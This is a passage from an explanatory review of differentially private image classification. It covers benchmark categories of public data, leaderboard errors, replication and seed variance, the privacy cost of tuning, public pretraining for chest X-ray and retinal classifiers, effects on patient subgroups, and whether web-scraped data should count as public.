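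The central rule is that each result belongs to one of four categories of public data.

| Category | Allowed pretraining | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| No public data | None | The purest measure of progress in private training |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.3 million labelled photographs | Probably the most widely used large image dataset |
| LAION-2B | Two billion captioned web images | The training data of OpenCLIP's largest model, ViT-G/14, representing the common practice of privately fine-tuning a CLIP model |
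| "Anything goes" | Any data that doesn't include the private images | The best accuracy anyone can reach by any means |

Mokhtari and colleagues acknowledge that results in the "anything goes" category may not be comparable with each other, and they don't treat any category as the main one. A hospital may be unable to use a huge uncurated dataset for legal, ethical or computational reasons, so a method that scores well with LAION-2B doesn't solve the problem for everyone.

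The private datasets are CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CheXpert and EyePACS. All four already existed, so researchers can compare private accuracy with years of non-private results. The paper recommends CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only for training from scratch, where class overlap isn't an issue and comparison with non-private results shows how far private training lags. The two medical datasets, CheXpert and EyePACS, are used to test public pretraining.

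CheXpert contains chest X-rays and EyePACS contains retinal photographs, two of the most common kinds of medical image in machine learning. An X-ray in CheXpert can have several labels, while each EyePACS photograph has one grade, and CheXpert has about six times as many training images. Most other public collections of retinal photographs have fewer than 100 images, probably too few for private training to work well.

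Benchmarks fix the privacy settings in advance. Results should use ε = 1, 3, 5 or 8, because there is no obvious way to say whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better than 95% at ε = 2. δ is the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, which gives 10⁻⁶ for CheXpert and 10⁻⁵ for EyePACS. This rule is mostly a convention, since a large change in δ changes ε only slightly. Researchers should also name the privacy accountant they used to calculate ε, so that readers can tell whether an improvement comes from a better model or a tighter calculation. Ideally, the accountant should compute ε exactly.

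Some settings allow only a linear probe on fixed features, from either a 28-layer Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-1K or OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14. This makes it possible to use methods that work only on convex problems, such as objective perturbation, which adds noise once to the function being minimized instead of to every gradient. Fixing the features also rules out the pretrained network as the reason two groups get different results. De and colleagues had released their network for Google's JAX framework, so Mokhtari and colleagues released comparable weights for PyTorch, which is more widely used.

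The last part of the design is to report zero-shot results, which show which private results only look impressive. Without them, someone could pretrain on a large web collection, fine-tune at ε = 1 and report a record, even though an existing model does better at ε = 0. An entry at ε = 0 is valid only if the pretraining set contains none of the private images, which is hard to check when the set has two billion images.

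In the benchmark's own experiments, good results on CIFAR-10 often did not predict good results on the medical tasks, which supports including those tasks.

### The state of the leaderboard

Mokhtari and colleagues built the leaderboard so that newcomers to private image classification could find the best results without knowing most of the literature. It lists the method, network, ε, δ, accuracy and accountant for each entry. Anyone can propose an addition. According to the *FAQ*, contributors should also provide code, as well as data and weights if their owners can release them.

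A mistake in a privacy proof can make a result meaningless without affecting its accuracy, so every entry starts out unverified until someone reports that they have reproduced it and believe the proof. This is a sensible response to cases like Rao and colleagues' 82.96% on CIFAR-10, whose proof has a gap. As of December 2026, though, the verification column appears to be blank for every entry.

The category names are also inconsistent. The paper's third category is LAION-2B, but the *FAQ* calls it "DataComp-2B", after a different collection of web images, and the leaderboard's ImageNet section calls it "DataComp-1B". Results that use LAION-2B appear under "anything goes". The leaderboard also has a category for CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pretraining, a pairing that the position paper criticized and the benchmark's design avoids.

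Many results are missing, including some of the best ones without public data:

- For ImageNet from scratch at ε = 8, the leaderboard gives De and colleagues' 32.4%. Sander and colleagues' 39.2% dates from the same year, and the position paper cites it.
- For CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the top entry without public data is 56.8%. Tramèr and Boneh had reached 60.3%, and the leaderboard includes their paper, but only at ε = 3. Tang and colleagues' 72.3% is absent, although Mokhtari and colleagues class that method as using no public data.
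- For EyePACS at ε = 1, the best entry without public data has an AUC of 55.6%, while the published paper reports 63.7%. The old figures seem to come from runs without normalization.

These omissions all make public data look more useful than it is. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the gain from ImageNet pretraining looks like 38 points instead of 22. On EyePACS at ε = 1, the gain in AUC is about 14 points on the leaderboard and under 6 in the paper.

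The leaderboard appears to overstate zero-shot accuracy. It credits OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14 with 99.75% on CIFAR-10, and the paper's text repeats the figure, but Wortsman reported 98.2% when announcing the model. The 99.75% is probably an AUC, since CIFAR-10 results elsewhere in the paper appear in pairs such as 99.75 and 94.57, where the second number is evidently the accuracy. A classifier can get close to 100% AUC more easily than 100% accuracy in this task. If it gives a cat photograph a score of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", it misclassifies the photograph, but the AUC can stay high because 0.4 may still be a higher cat score than almost any picture without a cat receives. An accuracy of 98.2% at ε = 0 still beats De and colleagues' 96.7% at ε = 8, but unlike 99.75%, it is below the roughly 99% reached by the best non-private classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

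Other labels are wrong too. A ScatterNet result of 55.18% on CIFAR-10 is marked as an AUC, though the paper reports it as an accuracy, and normalization raised the same network to 68.29%. The zero-shot category was meant to show when a zero-shot model already beats private results, but its best ImageNet entry is OpenCLIP at 80.1%. It omits BASIC-L, whose 85.7% beats the leaderboard's private entries of 84.4% at ε = 1 and 85.6% at ε = 2, so those entries wrongly appear to be records.

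Even a complete leaderboard would not show some differences between entries. The entries from De and colleagues use ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, so only two of the four match the benchmark's budgets. Their ImageNet entries use δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, while the benchmark's rule gives 10⁻⁷. By Sander and colleagues' formula, the stricter δ would raise ε from 8 to about 8.5. De and colleagues also used an older accountant that slightly overstates ε, which has the opposite effect. The leaderboard also has no column for whether the guarantee covers labels as well as images, or whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding an example or by replacing one, so readers would have to check each paper.

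### Which improvements hold up elsewhere

A fair comparison also requires that a method's advantage be real. Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 methods for private image classification that were published between 2020 and 2024 as the best available. They used the original code when possible and otherwise rewrote the method. All 11 gave results consistent with the published ones, but on other datasets, networks or privacy budgets, only seven fully delivered the claimed improvement.

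The four that fell short did so for different reasons:

- **ScaleNorm**, the extra normalization layer from Klause and colleagues, added about a point to a 16-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. After a better ordering of the network's existing layers had already raised accuracy to 74.1%, adding ScaleNorm lowered it to 73.0%.
- **Mixed ghost clipping**, a faster way to clip gradients, came with a record accuracy for pretrained transformers. The paper had no experiment separating the effect of the clipping from that of the pretraining. With one transformer, ordinary clipping did better, by 97.3% to 95.1%.
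- **Automatic clipping** rescales every gradient to nearly the same length, which removes the need to choose a clipping length. It was no more accurate than ordinary clipping on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. It does make tuning cheaper, which was one of its stated goals.
- **First-and-last-layer fine-tuning** had beaten both full fine-tuning and a linear probe in its original paper. On six datasets, Bao and Bindschaedler found it about as good as training the last layer alone, or slightly worse.

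Mixed ghost clipping is the clearest example of why results with public data need their own category. One experiment combined a new private algorithm with a strong pretrained network, and the improvement was credited to the algorithm.

The count of seven may be too high. It includes a method from Luo and colleagues that trains the last layer, the normalization layers and about 1% of the other weights. Bao and Bindschaedler confirmed that this method beat full fine-tuning on the three datasets in the original paper. But on Caltech 256, which contains photographs of 256 kinds of object, it reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for training only the last layer. The count also includes DP-Mix, Bao's own earlier method, which blends altered copies of an image before computing the gradient.

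Large batches and De and colleagues' technique of training on many altered copies of each image were among the most dependable techniques, but the benefit of the copies depends on the privacy budget. They added about six points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 but only 0.2 at ε = 0.1. The ranking of whole methods can also reverse. In the replication, Tramèr and Boneh's ScatterNet beat De and colleagues' network by 60.9% to 56.8% at ε = 1 but lost by 72.4% to 78.7% at ε = 8. A ranking from a benchmark with a single ε may therefore be wrong for someone working at a different one.

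Bao and Bindschaedler repeated Tang and colleagues' method, which pretrains on random patterns, then replaced the patterns with EuroSAT, a public collection of satellite photographs. At ε = 1, the patterns gave 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the satellite photographs gave 70.8%. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, both gave about 90.6%. Real photographs of an unrelated subject were no better than the random patterns, at least with this pretraining method.

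Small details can also matter as much as a new algorithm. The 16-layer network's accuracy at ε = 8 ranged from 65.7% to 74.1% depending only on the order of its normalization and activation layers. Results from the same recipe differ by one or two points between JAX and PyTorch. When methods were combined, their gains rarely added up, and some combinations did worse than one method alone.

### How much results vary between runs

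A neural network's accuracy depends partly on its random starting weights and the random order of its training images. DP-SGD also adds random noise. To measure the effect of this randomness, Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 500 different random seeds, the numbers that determine all the random choices in a run. They trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

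| Training | Privacy | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 77.6 | 0.68 | 76.0–79.6 |
| From scratch | ε = 8 | 66.6 | 0.93 | 64.1–68.6 |
| From scratch | ε = 1 | 42.5 | 0.81 | 40.2–45.7 |
| Pretrained | None | 98.3 | 0.02 | 98.2–98.3 |
| Pretrained | ε = 8 | 98.0 | 0.05 | 97.9–98.1 |
| Pretrained | ε = 1 | 97.8 | 0.09 | 97.5–98.1 |

The accuracies from scratch are far below the best published ones, so the table is useful for judging the spread of results but not the accuracy that is achievable. Pretraining made the results much steadier, cutting the standard deviation at ε = 1 to about a ninth of its from-scratch value. With this kind of pretrained network, a difference of half a point is probably real, but two single runs of the same method from scratch will often differ by a point or more. Hudişteanu and colleagues' 0.4-point lead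 over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 is well within that variation. The gain of 15 to 38 points from public pretraining in De and colleagues' experiments is far larger than it.

Selective reporting can produce false improvements. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, presents the best three runs as a new method and compares them with three random runs of the same method. A common rule of thumb counts an improvement as real if the two averages differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations. At ε = 1, this rule gave a false improvement in 397 of 1,000 simulations. A paired t-test, which checks whether the differences between matched runs are larger than chance would produce, gave a false improvement in 186 simulations, compared with about 50 if the runs had been chosen honestly.

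They therefore recommend the t-test together with a measure of effect size d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical standard deviation. Detecting a real effect reliably takes about 16/d² runs, so the usual three runs are enough only if d is above 2.3. De and colleagues' copies had d = 12, so three runs were enough. An effect of d = 0.5 would need 64 runs, and training from scratch with DP-SGD took about 8.5 times as long as ordinary training in the same tests.

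Picking the best seed is misleading and also violates privacy. The seed determines the noise, and the privacy guarantee assumes that an attacker can't predict that noise. A researcher who fixes the seed, or chooses it by a rule that others could repeat, gives away some of the randomness that protects the private images.

Without agreed categories of public data, even careful researchers can lose track of the best result. In their comparison with mixed ghost clipping, Bao and Bindschaedler reached 97.3% with ordinary clipping, higher than any result they knew of for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. They had only used a strong network and adjusted a few settings, and they don't call the result a meaningful improvement. Mehta and colleagues had already reached 98.8% at the same budget with features from JFT, and Bao and Bindschaedler's own transformer averaged 97.8% in the seed experiment.

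### The privacy cost of tuning

Published values of ε usually cover only the final training run, not the search for good settings, which also uses the private images. In the replication study's checklist, eight of the 11 papers do not account for the search. De and colleagues are listed among the other three, but their stated budgets exclude it, so at most two of the 11 papers count it.

In their benchmark, Mokhtari and colleagues searched over five clipping lengths, from 0.001 to 10, and also do not report the privacy loss from the search. As a rough guide, suppose that each of five runs has ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Simple addition gives a total of ε = 5. Sander and colleagues' formula, which accounts for the tighter composition of noisy steps, gives about 2.3. This total covers releasing all five models, provided that choosing among them uses no further private images. Publishing only the best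 one reveals less, and Papernot and Steinke developed ways to calculate the privacy loss in that case. A search over several settings at once can involve far more than five runs, so its privacy loss can be higher.

Sander and colleagues' low-compute trial runs reduce the computing time of the hyperparameter search but not its privacy loss. An organization that has to report an ε that accounts for the search can avoid this loss by choosing its settings on public images that resemble the private ones, if it has any. Public data can therefore help even when training starts from scratch, though the result would no longer count as using no public data.

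## Does public pretraining help on medical images?

Public pretraining usually makes private classifiers of medical images more accurate, but the gain varies widely. Pretraining on ImageNet raises AUC by about 13 points at ε = 3 when the private data are retinal photographs. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, the gain from ImageNet ranges from less than one point to 14 across studies. Networks pretrained on other chest X-rays do best, but those X-rays are also patient records.

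Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds: Transfermania, where public data cover sensitive tasks well, and Privacyland, where they don't. The question here is which one medicine belongs to. They suspected that many sensitive tasks belong to Privacyland. One of their examples was BASIC-L, which has 85.7% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet but scored 59.6% on PCam, a two-class test on patches of lymph node tissue where guessing gives 50%.

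Mokhtari and colleagues found the same weakness in OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, which is nearly perfect on CIFAR-10. Its zero-shot AUC was 59.1% on CheXpert's chest X-rays and 50.7%, about chance, on EyePACS's retinal photographs. So at ε = 0, medicine looks like Privacyland. But a network that classifies X-rays poorly before private training may still have features that the training can adapt.

### From everyday photographs to chest X-rays

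Berrada and colleagues made the strongest case for Transfermania. They fine-tuned all 72 million weights of NFNet-F0, a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with DP-SGD on 223,000 CheXpert X-rays. They measured the average AUC over five findings: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), fluid within them (edema) and solidified lung tissue (consolidation). They repeated the experiment on MIMIC-CXR with all of its labels. The table gives AUC in percent.

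| Private data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

On CheXpert, private training lowered performance by 3.6 points at ε = 1 and by 0.7 points at ε = 8. The best published result without privacy was 93.0%, from a combination of several networks.

Using batches of 4,096 X-rays helped by keeping the noise in each average gradient small. Averaging ten versions of the network saved during training for the final predictions also helped, without weakening the privacy guarantee. Training only the last layer, which had been enough when these researchers moved from JFT to ImageNet, did much worse on X-rays. They suspect this is because the public and private images differ more.

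Tramèr and colleagues count these results as evidence for Transfermania but point out that the study has no baseline trained privately from scratch. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the performance loss from privacy is small because of the pretraining or because CheXpert is large, since noise does less harm when there is more private data. The official test set has only 668 images, too few to draw strong conclusions from differences smaller than about a point.

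### Retinas and X-rays with and without public data

Mokhtari and colleagues ran the missing comparison on both medical datasets in their benchmark. They trained every classifier for 20 passes over the data in batches of 1,024, chose the best of five clipping lengths and averaged three runs. The table shows AUC in percent. The ScatterNet row shows results for a small convolutional network on ScatterNet features, and the CLIP row shows results for a two-layer network on frozen ViT-G/14 features.

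| Private data | Classifier | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | ScatterNet | None | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, from scratch | None | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, linear probe | ImageNet | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, full fine-tuning | ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
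| EyePACS | CLIP | LAION-2B | 65.5 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| CheXpert | ScatterNet | None | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, from scratch | None | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, linear probe | ImageNet | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, full fine-tuning | ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| CheXpert | CLIP | LAION-2B | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

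On EyePACS, ImageNet pretraining helps. At ε = 3, the fully fine-tuned Wide-ResNet scores 79.2%, compared with 66.4% for the best classifier trained without public data. The gain grows with the privacy budget, from 5.6 points at ε = 1 to 13.4 at ε = 8, whereas on CIFAR-10 it shrinks.

The difference probably comes from how much the features have to change. ImageNet features already separate cats from airplanes, so a pretrained network needs little private training to do well on CIFAR-10. They separate the grades of eye disease poorly, and a linear probe on them stays below 70% at every private budget in the table. Most of the gain comes from changing the features, which takes more budget than ε = 1 allows. Full fine-tuning beats the linear probe by only 1.6 points at ε = 1, but by 10.5 points at ε = 3.

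On CheXpert the gain is much smaller. Full fine-tuning from ImageNet beats the ScatterNet by 0.3 points at ε = 1 and 2.9 at ε = 8. A linear probe on ImageNet features does worse than the ScatterNet at every budget. It reaches only 75.9% even without privacy, so noise isn't the main reason it does badly. Mokhtari and colleagues pretrained this network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then gave it 224×224 X-rays. The mismatch may partly explain the poor result, because images that small contain little of the fine texture that matters in an X-ray.

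CLIP features do better than an untuned ScatterNet, but tuning the ScatterNet closed the gap. At ε = 3, it reached 82.2% after the researchers tried normalization, larger batches and the other techniques from the CIFAR-10 recipe. The best linear layer on CLIP features, tuned the same way, reached 82.0%. The difference is within the variation between runs, so the ScatterNet, which does not learn its features from images, matched CLIP features learned from two billion images.

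The number of private images helps explain why the two datasets differ. CheXpert has about six times as many training images as EyePACS. Without privacy, ImageNet pretraining adds 21.6 points to the Wide-ResNet on EyePACS but only 0.3 on CheXpert, where the X-rays alone are enough to train the network. With privacy, the network learns less from the X-rays, and pretraining adds 1.6 points at ε = 1 and 3.9 at ε = 8.

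More public data was not always better, either. On EyePACS, fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs beat using CLIP features learned from two billion captioned images at every privacy budget, partly because only the ImageNet network's features were updated. A CLIP model trained on another large web collection, DataComp-1B, did even worse. It scored about 65% at ε = 3, though careful normalization later raised this to 73%.

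### Techniques that worked on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe transferred unevenly to medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues applied its five steps in the original order at ε = 3, using ScatterNet and CLIP features, and kept a step only if it helped.

- **Normalization** was the most reliable step. On EyePACS it raised the ScatterNet's AUC from 57.1% to 66.4%, and on CheXpert from 79.2% to 81.0%. But two CLIP classifiers on CheXpert did slightly worse even with the best kind of normalization than with none.
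- **Larger batches** helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS. With a fixed number of passes, larger batches mean fewer updates, and the smaller dataset probably got too few. Training for more passes made larger batches useful there too, at least with the ScatterNet.
- **Weight standardization** raised the ScatterNet's AUC by 0.6 points on CheXpert and lowered it by 0.4 on EyePACS.
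- **Several altered copies of each image** mostly helped CLIP classifiers on CheXpert, by a few tenths of a point, and mostly hurt on EyePACS. The researchers used four or eight copies, because the 16 of the original recipe took too much computing time.
- **Parameter averaging** helped occasionally.

On EyePACS, normalization accounts for nearly all the improvement, and the other four steps together changed the ScatterNet's AUC by 0.3 points. The copies used random crops and mirror images, which suit photographs of objects. The researchers suggest that alterations designed for retinas might work better.

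Pretraining on random patterns, which gave the best CIFAR-10 results without real photographs, also gave mixed results on medical images. At ε = 1, a linear probe on the pretrained features scored 61.6% on EyePACS, compared with 59.8% for a linear layer on ScatterNet features, but on CheXpert it scored 76.8%, compared with 77.4% for ScatterNet.

### Pretraining on other patients' X-rays

If everyday photographs are a poor match for X-rays, other X-rays should be a better one. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries. They used one network design, ConvNeXt-Small, with 49.5 million weights, and compared these starting points:

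- random weights
- supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1K
- DINOv3, which learned without labels from about 1.7 billion web images
- supervised pretraining on 153,255 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, without privacy

A fifth network had the same X-ray pretraining, but under DP. The researchers fine-tuned each network on each collection without privacy and at four privacy budgets (ε ≤ 1, 3, 6 and 9). They measured the average AUC across atelectasis, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumonia and "no finding". The table gives the results in percent at ε ≤ 1 and the average over the five collections without privacy.

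| Private data | Training images | Random weights | ImageNet | DINOv3 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 12,000 | 52.2 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 90.5 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 77,870 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 73.7 |
| PadChest | 79,697 | 53.4 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 84.6 |
| CheXpert | 115,458 | 52.9 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| UKA-CXR | 137,902 | 51.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| Average | | 52.1 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 82.1 |
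| Average, no privacy | | 63.9 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 87.1 |

Pretraining on the same kind of image as the private task (in-domain pretraining) ranked first in 24 of the 25 combinations of collection and privacy setting and tied with DINOv3 in the other, UKA-CXR without privacy. Its average lead over ImageNet pretraining was 2.6 points without privacy and 15.3 at ε ≤ 1. The lead was largest, at 31.1 points, on VinDr-CXR, the smallest collection. As in the contrast between EyePACS and CheXpert, public data help most when private images are few.

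AUC can make a weak classifier look more useful than it would be in a clinic. At ε ≤ 1, with a decision threshold chosen on validation images, the in-domain networks detected 78% of the findings present and correctly cleared 72% of the X-rays without them. The rates for the ImageNet networks were 67% and 59%.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that the kind of image used in pretraining matters more than the training method. Switching from ImageNet to X-rays raised AUC by 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1, while switching from ImageNet to DINOv3 raised it by 6.4. But the switch to DINOv3 changed the amount of data as well as the method, since DINOv3 was trained on over 1,000 times as many images as the ImageNet network. The study also has no network that learned from X-rays without labels, because no public one existed for this design.

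The in-domain network also had an advantage because the researchers pretrained it to detect the same five findings as in the private task and kept its final layer, so it could already classify X-rays before private training began. On PadChest at ε ≤ 1, it performed best after one pass over the private images, and on VinDr-CXR after two. Private training added little in such cases, a complaint also made about pretraining on ImageNet and testing on CIFAR-10. A hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from the public labels can expect a smaller gain, although Chen and colleagues found that pretraining on X-rays labelled for other diseases still helps.

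Two details of the tuning also favoured the in-domain network. Its learning rate for private fine-tuning was half that of the other networks, so the comparison mixes the effect of the starting point with that of the learning rate. The 15.3-point lead is for full fine-tuning, which worked poorly for the ImageNet network. The researchers tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as well, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them, here about 2.2 million weights instead of 49.5 million. In tests on VinDr-CXR and CheXpert, LoRA raised the ImageNet network's AUC by an average of 10.0 points and the in-domain network's by 2.6. With the best fine-tuning method for each setting, the ImageNet network was 1.2 to 14.8 points behind the fully fine-tuned in-domain network.

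LoRA also gave the study's best private results on those two collections. At ε ≤ 1, the in-domain network reached 92.5% on VinDr-CXR and 81.0% on CheXpert, roughly halving the performance lost to private training.

To imitate use in a new hospital, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four collections and tested on the fifth. At ε ≤ 1, the average AUC was 76.5% for the in-domain network, 67.3% for DINOv3 and 62.9% for ImageNet. The in-domain network scored lower than ImageNet only on UKA-CXR, with 66.2% against 67.4%. Most UKA-CXR images come from intensive care, whereas the MIMIC-CXR patients had come to an emergency department, so X-rays from one setting may only partly match those from another.

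The guarantee in this study, like the one in the work of Berrada and colleagues, covers each X-ray rather than each patient. CheXpert averages 2.7 frontal X-rays per patient, so a typical patient gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

### Two baselines 24 points apart

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CheXpert at about ε = 1 and reached an AUC of 52.9%, barely above chance. Mokhtari and colleagues also trained from scratch on CheXpert at about ε = 1 and reached 76.9%. The table compares both groups' CheXpert AUCs, in percent, with those of Berrada and colleagues.

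| Study | Starting point | ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| Mokhtari and colleagues | Random weights | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| Mokhtari and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 78.5 | 87.6 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Random weights | 52.9 | 64.9 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 67.2 | 81.8 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR | 78.0 | 83.5 |

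The labels account for some of the difference. The two groups share three findings, but Mokhtari and colleagues also used edema and consolidation, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used pneumonia and "no finding". Only about 2% of the latter group's CheXpert training images are labeled positive for pneumonia. They also dropped side views and tested on 29,321 images whose labels a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. Even without privacy, their ImageNet network scored 5.8 points lower than its counterpart in Mokhtari and colleagues' study, which is a rough measure of how much harder their version of the task is. Most of the 24-point difference remains unexplained.

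The network's design and the training settings probably explain the rest:

- **Learning rate.** Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a constant 0.00001 for random weights, a value suited to small adjustments of a pretrained network. Mokhtari and colleagues used 0.001, which is 100 times larger. Both used versions of the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a small rate keeps the weights close to their random start. The first group's run had about seven times as many steps, which does not make up the difference.
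- **Network design.** ConvNeXt adds the output of each block to its input after multiplying it by a learned factor that starts at one millionth. A randomly initialized ConvNeXt therefore begins with nearly inactive blocks, and a small learning rate activates them slowly.
- **Batch size.** The batches held 128 images in the first study and 1,024 in the second, so the first had noisier average gradients.
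- **Clipping.** One group used a fixed clipping length, and the other chose the best of five.

With random weights, the ConvNeXt reached only 64.9% on CheXpert and 51.5% on VinDr-CXR even when trained without privacy. Privacy can't explain these low scores, which are the clearest sign of a training problem.

The apparent gain from pretraining therefore depends on the baseline. On CheXpert, ImageNet pretraining adds 14.3 points in one study and 1.6 in the other when the same network is compared with and without it. The 1.6-point gain falls to 0.3 when the baseline is the ScatterNet. The 14.3 is best read as the gain over a failed run, not over private training from scratch.

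A weak pretrained network can also make the gain from public pretraining look too small. At ε = 1, Berrada and colleagues scored 7.9 points higher than the ImageNet network of Mokhtari and colleagues, using a larger public set, larger batches and a network pretrained on pictures of normal size. Their 86.3% is about eight points above the 78.2% of the best classifier that used no public data. This difference is probably the fairest available estimate of what everyday photographs can add on CheXpert at ε = 1, although it compares results from two studies that may have used different test images.

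The eight-point gain from pretraining on photographs of things like dogs and furniture gives some support to Transfermania. The poor zero-shot results and weak linear probes are evidence against it, since the pretrained features become useful for X-rays only after private training has changed them. Public pretraining gives private training a better starting point on medical images, but it doesn't solve most of the task in advance, as it does for CIFAR-10.

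The 15.3-point average lead of in-domain pretraining calls for the same caution, because a better-tuned ImageNet network would probably narrow it. In the study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, private training lowered the ImageNet network's score on CheXpert by 14.6 points, four times the drop that Berrada and colleagues measured with larger batches. The ranking is more secure, because in-domain pretraining scored higher on every collection at every privacy budget, in most cases by far more than the variation between runs.

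### Effects on groups of patients

A classifier can have a good average AUC and still perform poorly for some patients. Private training could make this worse because clipping limits how far any image can move the weights, so a few unusual patients have little influence. The noise is also the same for groups of every size, so it hides the contribution of 100 patients much more than that of 100,000. Berrada and colleagues list earlier experiments in which private training widened accuracy gaps between groups or classes by about 2.5 to 20 points.

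Their own pretrained networks did not show this pattern. They fine-tuned 20 networks on MIMIC-CXR with privacy at ε = 8 and another 20 without privacy. They divided patients by age, sex, race and type of insurance, and by some combinations of these, then subtracted each group's AUC from the overall AUC. On average, this shortfall was about the same with and without privacy for groups of every size, although the difference varied more for small groups. Stricter privacy did increase the largest shortfall among groups, which was higher with privacy than without for race and sex, and lower for age and insurance.

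Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared men, women and three age bands, and recorded the AUC of the worst-performing group. The table gives that AUC at ε ≤ 1, averaged over the five collections, and shows how many points AUC fell with private training, both for the worst group and for all patients together.

| Starting point | Worst group's AUC | Loss, worst group | Loss, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
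| Random weights | 49.8 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet | 61.3 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| DINOv3 | 66.3 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

With in-domain pretraining, the worst-served group did better than the average patient did with any of the other three starting points. Private training reduced performance for the worst-served group by an amount within one point of the reduction for all patients, except with DINOv3, where the group's reduction was 3.1 points larger. Disadvantaged patients therefore benefit from a better starting point mostly because the classifier is better overall.

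The gap between groups can mislead when reported alone. Without pretraining, the AUC gap between the best and worst age bands was 3.6 points at ε ≤ 1, the smallest of any starting point, because the network was close to guessing for everyone. The in-domain network had a gap of 4.4 points, up from 3.9 without privacy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst group's AUC alongside the gap.

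The models performed worst on patients aged 70 or over in 20 of the 25 combinations of collection and starting point. The gaps between men and women were smaller, at 0.5 to 1.9 points on average. Some of these figures are based on very few people. VinDr-CXR has no usable age for 84% of its test images, and its oldest age group has 69 X-rays, about three of which show atelectasis. The study doesn't cover race because the curated lists of these collections don't include it.

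Very rare conditions remain a problem that average results can hide. Berrada and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with some of the cat pictures removed. With a quarter or half of the cats left, the private network recognized them about as well as a non-private network of the same overall accuracy. With a tenth left, about 500 pictures, it never labelled an image as a cat, although its overall accuracy was about 75%. Medical datasets often have classes of this size. For example, only 782 of the 77,870 ChestX-ray14 training images carry a pneumonia label.

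## Should data scraped from the web count as public?

In a privacy proof, scraped images can count as public because the guarantee covers only the private images. Whether the finished model should then be called private is disputed. Tramèr and colleagues argue that calling it private is often misleading, because the web contains personal information that people never meant for this use, and a model can leak that information. An audit of one large web-scraped dataset found a lot of personal information, and attacks on fine-tuned classifiers can detect which images were used in pretraining. The harm is easier to see in models that generate text or images than in classifiers, which output only class scores.

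### Public in what sense?

The position paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. It begins by noting that people put information online with some use in mind. A researcher who prints an email address on a publication expects questions about the publication. Anyone can find the address, but the researcher has not agreed to every use of it. Other information gets online by accident or because someone else posted it.

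Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². This is a very strict guarantee, under which one message can change the probability of any result by only about 11%. When a user called Peter W. types the beginning of a sentence about his own phone number, the model completes it correctly and adds his fax number, postal address and email address. The company replies that it has not broken its privacy promise, because the guarantee covers only the chat messages and the number came from a technical report that Peter W. had sent to the government years before.

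The company is imaginary, but Peter W. is a real person whose phone number GPT-2 reproduces. The company's reply is correct, but few people in his position would accept it.

He at least posted the number himself. Tramèr and colleagues also describe people who didn't know that their data were online:

- GPT-2's training text included a log of several thousand chat messages in which a few people discussed sensitive political and social topics, probably unaware that anyone was recording them.
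- Many surveillance cameras have so little security that anyone can watch their live video on the web.
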